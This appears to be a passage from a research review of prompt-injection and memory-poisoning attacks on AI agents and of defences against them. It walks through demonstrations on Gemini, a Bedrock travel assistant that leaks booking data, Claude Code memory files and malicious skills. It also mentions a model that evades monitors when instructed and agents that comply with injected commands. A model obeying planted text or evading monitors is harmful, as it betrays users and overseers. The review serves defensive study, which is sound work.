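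Descriptive texts were much less likely than directive ones to make an agent exceed its authority, for instance by sending an email without the user's approval, since the agent could treat a polite request as optional. But they were better at getting the agent to leak sensitive information. They had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection. When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4 mini flagged 85% of the directive texts but only 6% of the descriptive ones.

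Torres and colleagues also put a standard injection from AgentDojo into the same systems. The agents saved it about as often as the other texts, but it affected later requests in at most 16.7% of cases. It was written for immediate effect, so it seldom resembled the later requests and the systems seldom retrieved it. A false email address has an advantage because the user's own request triggers its retrieval.

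## Observations of deployed agents

The experiments so far measured how often attacks succeed in settings that researchers built. Evidence from products in use comes from security researchers who demonstrate an attack on a real assistant, often just once, or search emails, websites and software collections for text aimed at agents. Demonstrations show that outside text can influence a later action, and searches show that people are trying to make this happen. Neither method gives a success rate, because nobody counts how often agents read such text and ignore it.

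### False memories in Gemini

Google's assistant Gemini can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. As a safeguard, it generally does not call sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted text. But according to a case record in PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the restriction covered only the conversation turn in which the text arrived. Security researcher Johann Rehberger exploited this gap in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025).

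In the demonstration, a user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document make Gemini write in its summary that it should save certain facts if the user replies with a word such as "yes" or "no". The summary ends by offering to say more about Einstein. When the user accepts, Gemini stores the false claims that the user is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat.

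The only new input in the second turn is the user's harmless reply, and Gemini treats saving the memory as something the user wants. By then the safeguard no longer applied, though it had not weakened. Rehberger recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a conversation. An attentive user could have noticed the attack, because the condition appeared in the summary and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory.

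Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, and Rehberger mentions no fix in his post. Techzine reports that, after earlier demonstrations, Google had restricted the links that attackers used to send data out of Gemini but had not dealt with delayed tool calls. Rehberger ran the test on his own account, and it harmed nobody.

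### A web page in a travel assistant's memory

Text can also reach memory through an automatic summary, without any reply from the user. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The researchers built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, using Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation. The service then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, for up to a year if the developer chooses.

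In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a page with hidden instructions. These imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summarising model's instructions, so part of the page looked like instructions to that model. The assistant behaved normally for the rest of the session, but the summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them.

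The summary moved the text from a tool result, the lowest-ranked part of the context, to the system instructions, the highest-ranked part. The attacker sent nothing new in the second session, as in the sleeper attacks that Li and colleagues describe.

Unit 42 ran the assistant without Guardrails, an optional Bedrock filter that can block prompt injection. Unit 42 does not consider the attack a flaw in Amazon's platform, and Amazon responded that the existing filter provides effective protection. The researchers published no run with the filter on, so the demonstration applies only to developers who leave it off. They played both attacker and victim, and nobody was harmed.

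### Rewritten memory files in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco changed the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without needing the model to save anything. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to set up a software project. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package contains an installation script that overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects. The script also changes a settings file so that the attacker's text enters the context before every request, and it turns the memory feature back on if the user has disabled it.

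Researchers tested a version of the Claude agent that loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt. They first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it. They then planted insecure practices framed as project requirements. When they asked where to store a secret key for an outside service, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code. It advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

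Of the three demonstrations, this one comes closest to showing a weakened safety response, because the agent gave no warning. Cisco says that a healthy assistant would have recommended safer storage, but it did not publish an unmodified agent's answer to the same question or the number of runs. Even with that comparison, deception could explain the result, because the agent may have believed that the project required the practice.

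A script that can rewrite these files could probably steal the user's keys directly, but changing the memory lets the attacker influence the agent's advice long after the installation. The attacker also doesn't have to get the agent to overwrite its own instruction files, which Gadgil and colleagues found difficult with coding agents.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. This change gives the planted text less authority but does not stop a script from changing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets users and scripts running with their privileges change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

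Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, describes in its introduction a single poisoned memory spreading between users and to helper agents. Cisco's article demonstrates persistence for only one user, lists the spread of bad practices to colleagues as a possible consequence, and mentions no victims.

### A category for poisoned memory

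Practitioners now treat such attacks as a problem in their own right. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025, with a category called "Memory & Context Poisoning". The category's co-lead explains in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the defining feature of these attacks is persistence, meaning the agent continues to trust an attacker's content after first reading it. That content can include false facts as well as commands.

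The co-lead's main example is the attack on Claude Code, which their own team at Cisco discovered. The category is therefore good evidence of how practitioners classify the problem, but not of how common it is.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of attempts to change assistants' memories outside a laboratory involves ordinary businesses. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that open an assistant with a request already filled in. The request tells the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

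Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies are probably the 31 organisations that Ahad and colleagues mention. Freely available tools can generate the links. The prompt reaches the assistant as part of the user's own message, so training a model to distrust tool results would not help.

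The count covers only attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the text or whether any later recommendation changed. Its researchers found that effectiveness differed between assistants and changed over time, and some previously reported behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. The report's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a contract because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical.

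All 50 prompts contained a command to remember something, but the resulting memory could look like an ordinary preference. Microsoft suggests that an assistant that trusts a website might also trust comments that strangers post there, which would give a malicious comment more influence. In that case, a harmless-looking memory would weaken the assistant's response to a separate attack. Field evidence would need to show this effect, but Microsoft presents it only as a risk, without a test or a real case.

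### Commands on public websites

Several groups have searched the web for text aimed at AI systems. Unit 42 based *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, on its company's monitoring of web traffic. A Google study published in April 2026 used Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used the same archive and added results from two search engines that index internet servers.

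| Search | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | The company's own detections | 12 published cases and 22 techniques, with no total number of pages |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Known phrases, then a Gemini model, then human review | A 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, with no totals |
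| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus server search results | 3,963 phrases, then human review | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |

In the archived part of the third search, about eight pages in a million contained an injection. In all three searches, most injections were crude. Google found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with few attempts to steal data. In the third search, only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

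Unit 42 describes more serious aims. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make an automated reviewer approve the ad. Other pages told agents to send $5,000 to a payment account or delete a database. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively "weaponizing" the technique, but it rates severity by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome. It knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the scam page fooling a deployed reviewing system.

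The searches also differ in how often the injected text was hidden. Unit 42 found 37.8% of injections in plainly visible text, while about 87% of those in the third search were classified as invisible to people. Part of this difference is probably because about half of the injections in the third search were in the headers that servers send with a page, which browsers do not display.

Only the third search also tested whether models obeyed the injected commands. Thirteen models summarised pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. Commercial models followed the injected command in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. In six runs, a model identified the command as malicious but still complied, so recognising an attack does not guarantee a safety response. The researchers did not test whether the injected text affected later actions.

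### Why searches miss harmless-looking text

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that 99% of the injections it found directly ordered the model to change its task. The researchers searched for phrases typical of such orders and acknowledge that this method misses implicit manipulation, so the figure does not show that harmless-looking injections are rare. Google began by searching for similar phrases, as did Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Microsoft recommends that security teams search for words such as "remember" and "trusted".

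A page can give a false account number without containing any of these phrases. In the supplier case, the firm's records would show a payment to a known supplier, requested by an employee. Investigators might classify the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine the agent's memory. Field evidence of attacks that use purely benign injected content would therefore be scarce even if such attacks were common.

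Demonstrations on real products fill a small part of this gap. Choi and colleagues misled browser and coding agents with false records that did not need to contain instructions. But these were also researchers' tests rather than criminal attacks.

### Malicious skills

Skill files provide stronger evidence of criminal activity. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections, ClawHub and skills.sh, using fixed rules and several models. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 of them (1.9%) were malicious.

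Snyk's scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, not the 36% given in Snyk's headline. The headline also reports 1,467 "malicious payloads", but this is the number of skills with any security flaw, including accidental ones such as a password left in a file. The number of attackers is probably well below 76, because Snyk counted copies under different names separately and linked one account to more than 40 skills with the same pattern.

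All the confirmed malicious skills contained harmful code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. Snyk argues that the injected text prepares an agent to run code it would otherwise reject. In its example, a skill tells the agent to treat security warnings as part of a test, then to run a setup script that steals passwords.

Of these reports, Snyk's most directly describes early text intended to weaken a later safety response, although that text is openly manipulative. Snyk did not publish a comparison with agents that received only the request to run the set-up script. Such scripts are routine in software projects, so some agents might have run it without the early text.

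A skill can also pass inspection because its harmful content has not been added yet. Among the malicious skills, 21% fetched instructions or code from an outside server when they ran, compared with 2.9% of all ClawHub skills. The publisher can keep this material harmless during review and replace it later. A check at installation would then miss the attack, however well it recognised malicious text.

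Eight of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its results. A related report, *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, found that one skill posing as an official tool had nearly 100 installations. Some of the people who installed it may have been harmed, but Snyk does not assume that every malicious skill succeeds. The installation count does not show whether any agent warned its user before running the code.

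## Tests of safety training and filters

Companies protect their agents from injected text mainly by training the model to disregard commands from untrusted sources and by running filters on what the agent reads, stores or does. Both methods now stop most overt commands in published tests. They are much less effective against harmless-looking text that an agent stores and uses when handling a later request.

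### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers teach models that system messages outrank tool output by training them on examples in which messages conflict. Suppose a user asks for last night's basketball score, and one of two search results contains an order to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should ignore the order and report the score from the other result. Developers can teach this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the ones rated higher more likely. A second model can write new conflicts during training to keep the examples difficult.

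OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 Mini before and after such training. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. The model did as well as before on difficult science questions, but its win rate against an older model in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

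The basketball example also shows a gap in this training. To answer correctly, the model has to rely on the search result that contains the score. If an attacker had changed the score instead of adding an instruction, the model would have reported the false score, and a grader with the same information would have marked the answer correct. The training rewards an agent for using facts from tool results while ignoring instructions in them. That is sensible for most web pages, but it does not protect a firm whose supplier's website lists a false account number.

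Developers also train models against injection attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for effective malicious instructions. The model learns to resist these instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

### Developers' own results

On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model scored 99.99% on the instruction-ranking test. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

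Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier. For older models, VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

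| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% with 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacker adapts | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
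| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The tests differ, so the rows do not form a single ranking. Two comparisons, each within a single test, show progress. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the rate for adaptive attacks on coding fell from 2.09% to 0.41% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have since had successors, so current models may do better still.

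Attack success rates vary widely between models and between settings. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but was often vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks sent directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. A company therefore needs results for the kind of agent it uses.

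A low success rate for one attempt is also a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail nearly every time in others. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives a failure rate of 19% over 100 attempts, based on 0.21% for one. The true figure is probably lower for the same reason, unless the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

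A result of zero also does not rule out occasional failures. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of those Opus 5 might encounter, up to about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Results also depend on which attacks are used. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and defeated most of them, although many had looked strong in their original tests.

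### Immediate attacks and stored content

Each repeated attempt in these tests is a new attack, so the tests do not measure what happens when an agent stores an attacker's text during one request and uses it in another. GPT-6 Astra's card includes a test that runs over several turns, in which an automated attacker reads the model's answers and changes its strategy. But the attacker plays the user, and the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. It shows that Astra resists persistent users better than earlier models, but it does not show how Astra treats a false fact in its own memory.

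Li and colleagues found that attacks using a corrupted fact succeeded much more often when the fact came from an earlier request than when it appeared in the same request. For GPT-5.4, the success rate was 0.7% within a single request. Across requests, it was 14.0% through memory, 51.3% through the conversation history and 63.3% through skills. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rate rose from 2.7% to between 49.3% and 66.7%.

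A test that ends with the request cannot detect harm that happens later. If the agent does nothing harmful before the request ends, the test counts the attack as a failure, even if the agent has saved the attacker's text. In 51.8% of Li and colleagues' runs with instructions planted in memory, the agent's memory was updated but the attack did not succeed. Some of the saved content could still cause harm later.

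Storage can also remove the clues that a model is trained to use to spot injected commands. A command on a web page comes from a low-ranked source and usually conflicts with what the user wants. Once stored, the text may return as a memory record or, as in Unit 42's travel assistant, as part of the system instructions. It may also fit the later request, as when an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier and the stored account number seems to help with the task.

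A model's rank in an immediate test can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro was safer than DeepSeek-R1 in the direct test with planted instructions but much more vulnerable when the instructions came through skills.

Some resistance carries over. GPT-5.4 never followed a planted instruction that was still in its conversation history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memories about tool use in *Hidden in Memory*. Both attacks involved a command, which is what the training covers.

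### Filters that see one item

An *input filter* checks a document, message or tool result before the agent reads it. It works best on text that looks like an attack. Two of the four classifiers that Ahad and colleagues tested detected none of the false policies, and the guard model in the AgentREVEAL experiments reacted mostly to the user's harmful request rather than to the page. An input filter also checks each item separately, so it cannot tell a true statement from a false one that looks the same.

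An *output filter* inspects the agent's answer or its next action. It has the advantage of seeing what the agent is about to do, however the agent came to do it. But it can easily pass an action that the user requested if only one detail is wrong. In the supplier case, the payment has four parts:

| Part of the payment | Where it comes from | Does it match the employee's request? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The request | Yes |
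| The supplier | The request | Yes |
| The amount | The invoice | Yes, the employee asked the agent to pay that invoice |
| The account number | The agent's memory | The request does not mention one |

A filter that compares the payment with the user's request finds no contradiction. If it blocked every action containing a value the user did not supply, it would block nearly every payment, because people rarely give account numbers. This helps explain why AlignmentCheck, which makes this comparison, did little against Choi and colleagues' false data.

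An output filter can do better if it has independent information about what is allowed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* tests AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against handwritten rules. In this test, the rules blocked actions that would have changed something for a recipient not on an approved list. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, AgentSpec stopped the attacks on all six models tested.

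The list reflected one model's normal behaviour, however, and the filter blocked 50–90% of harmless runs on two other models. Rules for one set of tools also failed almost completely on another, because a rule about sending a Slack message doesn't cover sending an email. When an attacker split a harmful task into steps that were each allowed, AgentSpec never intervened.

### Checking what the agent stores

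A filter can also inspect content when the agent saves it. Li and colleagues compared three defences on stored attacks, using 450 cases for each of four models. They divided the cases equally by type of attack (planted instructions, instructions with a gap, and corrupted facts) and by where the attack was stored (conversation history, memory, and skills).

The simplest defence added instructions about reliability to the agent's prompt. Another used the guard model LlamaGuard to check tool results and mark unsafe ones as untrusted. The most extensive defence used AgentDoG, a guard model designed for agents, to check both tool results and proposed changes to memory and skills. It blocked changes classified as unsafe before the agent could save them.

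| Defence | Overall | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 36.9% | 14.7% | 42.4% | 33.3% |
| Added instructions | 21.4% | 34.2% | 13.3% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Guard on tool results | 19.8% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| Checks on tool results and saved content | 16.4% | 22.2% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

All three defences helped. The most extensive one roughly halved the overall attack success rate, but about one attack in six still succeeded. The effect of the added instructions varied the most across models. They cut the success rate by more than half on DeepSeek-R1 but hardly changed it on either Qwen model.

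The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from checking saved content. The most extensive defence also used a different guard model, AgentDoG, and it blocked changes to memory or skills, whereas LlamaGuard only marked text as untrusted. A clearer test would run AgentDoG with and without the check on saved content. In a third of the cases, the attacker's text stayed in the conversation history, so the agent made no such change for the guard to block.

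These rates also combine planted instructions and false facts. A guard that stopped every planted instruction but no false facts could produce a similar average, and the supplier would still lose the payment. To judge each defence's drawbacks, a company would also need to know how often it blocks genuine updates, such as a change of address.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the defence. Undefended Qwen3.5-Flash had a lower attack success rate than each of the other three models with its best defence, though its rate was only 0.4 points below that of the defended Llama. The lower rate was not a result of completing fewer of its users' tasks.

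### Scoring a whole conversation

A trajectory check can use evidence that no single item contains. Developers already run some checks of this kind. Whenever GPT-6 Astra is used with tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs of misaligned behaviour. The monitoring system is based on one that OpenAI uses internally to inspect whole runs, including the model's reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instruct it to. The supplier attack raises a different problem, because the deceived agent believes the payment is routine and its reasoning would describe it that way.

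Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a check for conversations that become harmful gradually. It calculates three signals at each turn t. S₁ measures how far the conversation has moved from its original subject. S₂ measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about the people and organisations mentioned. S₃ measures whether refusals are becoming less frequent. The simplest version scales S₁ and S₃ to lie between 0 and 1 and adds the signals:

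risk(t) = 0.35 S₁(t) + 0.45 S₂(t) + 0.20 S₃(t)

If the scaled signals were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the risk would be 0.14 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.51, above the default warning level of 0.45. A small neural network called CRA-Net learns from examples to combine the signals more flexibly. A variant, CRA-Net DA, is trained to ignore features that identify a particular type of attack.

Mishra and colleagues tested these on artificial conversations of eight user turns. Half were harmful, and each type of attack had harmless counterparts on similar subjects. Many conversations in the first set reused the same sentences, so the researchers made a second set with reworded sentences. The table gives two measures. *Separation* is the chance that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless conversations flagged at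 a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful ones.

| Method | Separation, original | False alarms, original | Separation, reworded | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 66.7% | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.83 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.92 | 29.2% | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading everything | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% |

CRA-Net's nearly perfect first result depended partly on familiar wording. The DA variant handled rewording better but flagged more than one in six harmless conversations. An ordinary language model that read the whole transcript made no mistakes on either set, though it costs more to run and requires sending the conversation to an outside company. Its result suggests that access to the history may matter more than a specialised way of scoring it. To confirm that, researchers would have to give the same model each message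 separately.

The detector did much worse on attack types absent from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two types of attack and tested it on a third, separation on the original set was 1.00 for gradual pressure on the model, 0.45 for requests split into fragments and 0.00 for the gradual collection of personal information. Zero means that every harmful conversation scored lower than every harmless one. The harmless conversations in the personal-information test were about famous historical figures and contained many names, which the detector scored as sensitive disclosures. Training on four types and testing on a fifth raised the average to only 0.63, or 0.65 for the DA variant.

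On conversations written by people, CRA-Net scored 0.92 at ranking 750 gradual attacks above 222 ordinary chats. But its threshold, chosen beforehand on artificial data, was poorly suited to these conversations, so it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with false alarms in 1.8% of the ordinary chats.

The threshold the researchers recommend for actual use also needs further testing. With a threshold of 0.476, CRA-Net DA flagged every ordinary chat used to set the threshold, and with 0.492 it flagged none. The researchers report that it caught 90% of attacks at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold cannot catch more attacks in the same data, so the two detection rates cannot both come from the same test set. A system that goes from flagging all of the ordinary chats to flagging none over a difference of 0.016 would also be difficult to rely on.

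In all these tests, the user was the attacker. Mishra and colleagues describe context poisoning, an attack in which misleading text in the history affects later answers, but leave it for a later version of the benchmark. The signals would probably not help in the supplier case, because the conversation stays on topic, discloses nothing unusual and contains no refusals that could become less frequent.

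### Detecting changes inside the model

DART, the detector introduced in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, looks for an attack's effect on the model itself. It reads the model's hidden state (its internal numerical values) after each new piece of context, such as a user message or tool result. Because DART needs access to these values, the researchers tested it on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

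Let h₀ be the hidden state after the system instructions, and hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁ the states before and after item i. From examples, the researchers find a direction u along which attacks tend to move the hidden state. Each item's score is its movement in that direction:

rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u

DART adds up the scores. The intermediate states cancel, so the total after item t depends only on the first and last states:

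Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

It raises an alarm when Aₜ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10% of harmless runs should exceed it. Several small movements together can therefore trigger an alarm.

Ordinary items also move the hidden state, and over a long run these movements can hide an attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmless items initially scored about −6 on average. After five of them, the total would be −30, and an injection scoring +20 would raise it to −10, still below where it began. The researchers therefore remove from u the average movement of harmless items and the main ways those movements vary. This variation mostly reflects an item's position in the run and whether it came from the user or a tool. On runs with injected commands, the correction raised the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

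Tests of the corrected detector used two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, a user divides a harmful task into steps that each look acceptable on their own. In ASEval, harmful instructions appear in an otherwise normal run.

| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100% | 60–85% |
| False alarms, average | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |

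The detection results are good evidence that a trajectory check can catch attacks that AgentSpec misses by judging each action separately. But DART's 12% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, DART would raise about 120 false alarms for each real attack. The zero false-alarm rate for ASEval is more encouraging, but with only 40 harmless runs per model, the true rate could be several per cent.

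When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder that quotes the highest-scoring item and tells the model not to follow it. DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, but a quarter still succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the model's final response was not a refusal, so the success rates do not directly measure completed harmful actions.

The reminder sometimes made small models more vulnerable. In a test of single injected commands, data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 87% of the time with DART, up from 33%, even though the detector had worked. The researchers suggest that the model read the quoted command as a new instruction. Among four larger models, the reminder stopped all or most of these attacks on three and only a few on the fourth.

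DART did fairly well on unfamiliar injections. When the researchers fitted its direction on three of AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces and tested it on the remaining one, separation averaged 0.93. A version fitted on one style of injected command recognised another style with 96% accuracy. DART did worse when the agent chose an unsafe action without any injection. On Agent-SafetyBench, which contains such cases, separation was at most 0.65–0.71 for the more capable models.

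A further test on Qwen3-8B shows that DART, at its normal threshold, mostly detects that someone has injected an instruction. It flagged 100% of malicious injected commands and 98% of harmless commands presented in the same way, but none of the long, harmless passages without a command. The direction also contains some information about harm, since the researchers could still separate malicious from harmless goals when the surrounding text was identical.

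This makes it a poor match for a false account number, which gives no instruction. When the agent later makes the payment, its action resembles an ordinary tool call, as the unsafe actions in Agent-SafetyBench did. Stored text could cause another problem if the software places it in the system instructions at the start of a new session. The text would then already have influenced h₀, the state from which DART measures every later change, so subtracting h₀ could cancel some or all of the text's effect.

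## Tests of designs that restrict what injected content can influence

A filter has to recognise an attack, which is hard when the attack is an ordinary-looking account number. Some designs instead limit what outside text can affect, however harmless it looks. They keep raw tool results away from the main model, set the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, judge each action outside the conversation, or record where each memory came from.

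Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which tests only immediate attacks. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks spans more than one session. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that a design would stop the supplier attack.

### Keeping raw tool results out of the main context

In the *AgentSys* design, the main agent never reads a raw tool result. Before it calls a tool, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent, which sees neither the user's request nor the conversation, reads the result and fills in the fields. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, a validator model compares the call with the user's request. If the validator rejects the call, another model deletes passages that look like instructions, and the worker starts again.

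With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. Isolation alone reduced it to 2.2%, while the validator and deletion step without isolation reduced it only to 8.6%. When there was no attack, the full system completed 64.4% of tasks, about the same as the undefended agent (63.5%), but used four times as many tokens. With isolation alone, task completion fell to 56.1%, which is consistent with the objection that isolation can lose information a task needs.

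Some attacker text can still get through because a text field can contain anything and the main agent accepts any reply in valid JSON, a standard data format. When the researchers told the worker to add an extra field to its reply, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time. Attacks that a model had refined succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in banking tasks.

In the supplier case, the outcome depends on which fields the main agent requests. If it requests only delivery times, the false account number should never reach it, and the attack would end on the first day. If it also requests payment details to keep its records current, the number arrives as an ordinary value, with no embedded instruction that could be removed. The validator checks only the workers' tool calls, so it would not check the main agent when it saves the number or makes the payment a week later. *AgentSys* reports no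 test across sessions.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models. One model writes the whole plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. The other, which has no tools, reads outside text and returns values, such as an address, for the program to use. Injected text can change those values but cannot add a step to the plan.

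A correct plan can still do harm if it uses a wrong value. In an example from Dongol, injected text makes the second model copy the user's notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks the labels before each tool call. Dongol also shows that labels that follow only copied data do not record when an untrusted value affects which of two actions the plan takes.

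The places where CaMeL could stop the supplier attack include the save and the payment. A plan to report delivery times includes a save only if the agent's standing instructions call for one. If the agent does save the number, a rule against paying untrusted recipients would block the payment a week later, provided the number still had its label. Without the label, the number would look like the firm's own data. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES, a similar design from 2025, erases its labels at the end of each run.

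The same rule also blocks honest payments, because account numbers often come from invoices and other documents that the agent has to read. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension, CaMeLoT, on AgentDojo without any attacks. Both systems blocked 17 of the 97 tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. Three tests give different figures for how many ordinary tasks agents complete with CaMeL:

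| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, strict version | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 50.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the first two tests, and the third test included no attacks. In the *AgentSys* test, it used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Some tasks failed because of poor planning rather than the restrictions. In 22 of the 97 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, both systems allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted.

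CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any step runs and can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model which path fails so that the model can add the missing step. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. Still, a firm could use a rule about order to require confirmation before every payment.

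### Judging each action outside the conversation

If earlier text has made an agent less careful, a checker that never read the text should be unaffected. Two designs from April 2026 use this idea.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an auditor model between the agent and its tools. The auditor receives the standing instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls, but no raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether the details match what the user specified or what the record contains. If a check fails, the auditor returns the reason and the agent proposes a new call, which runs without a second audit.

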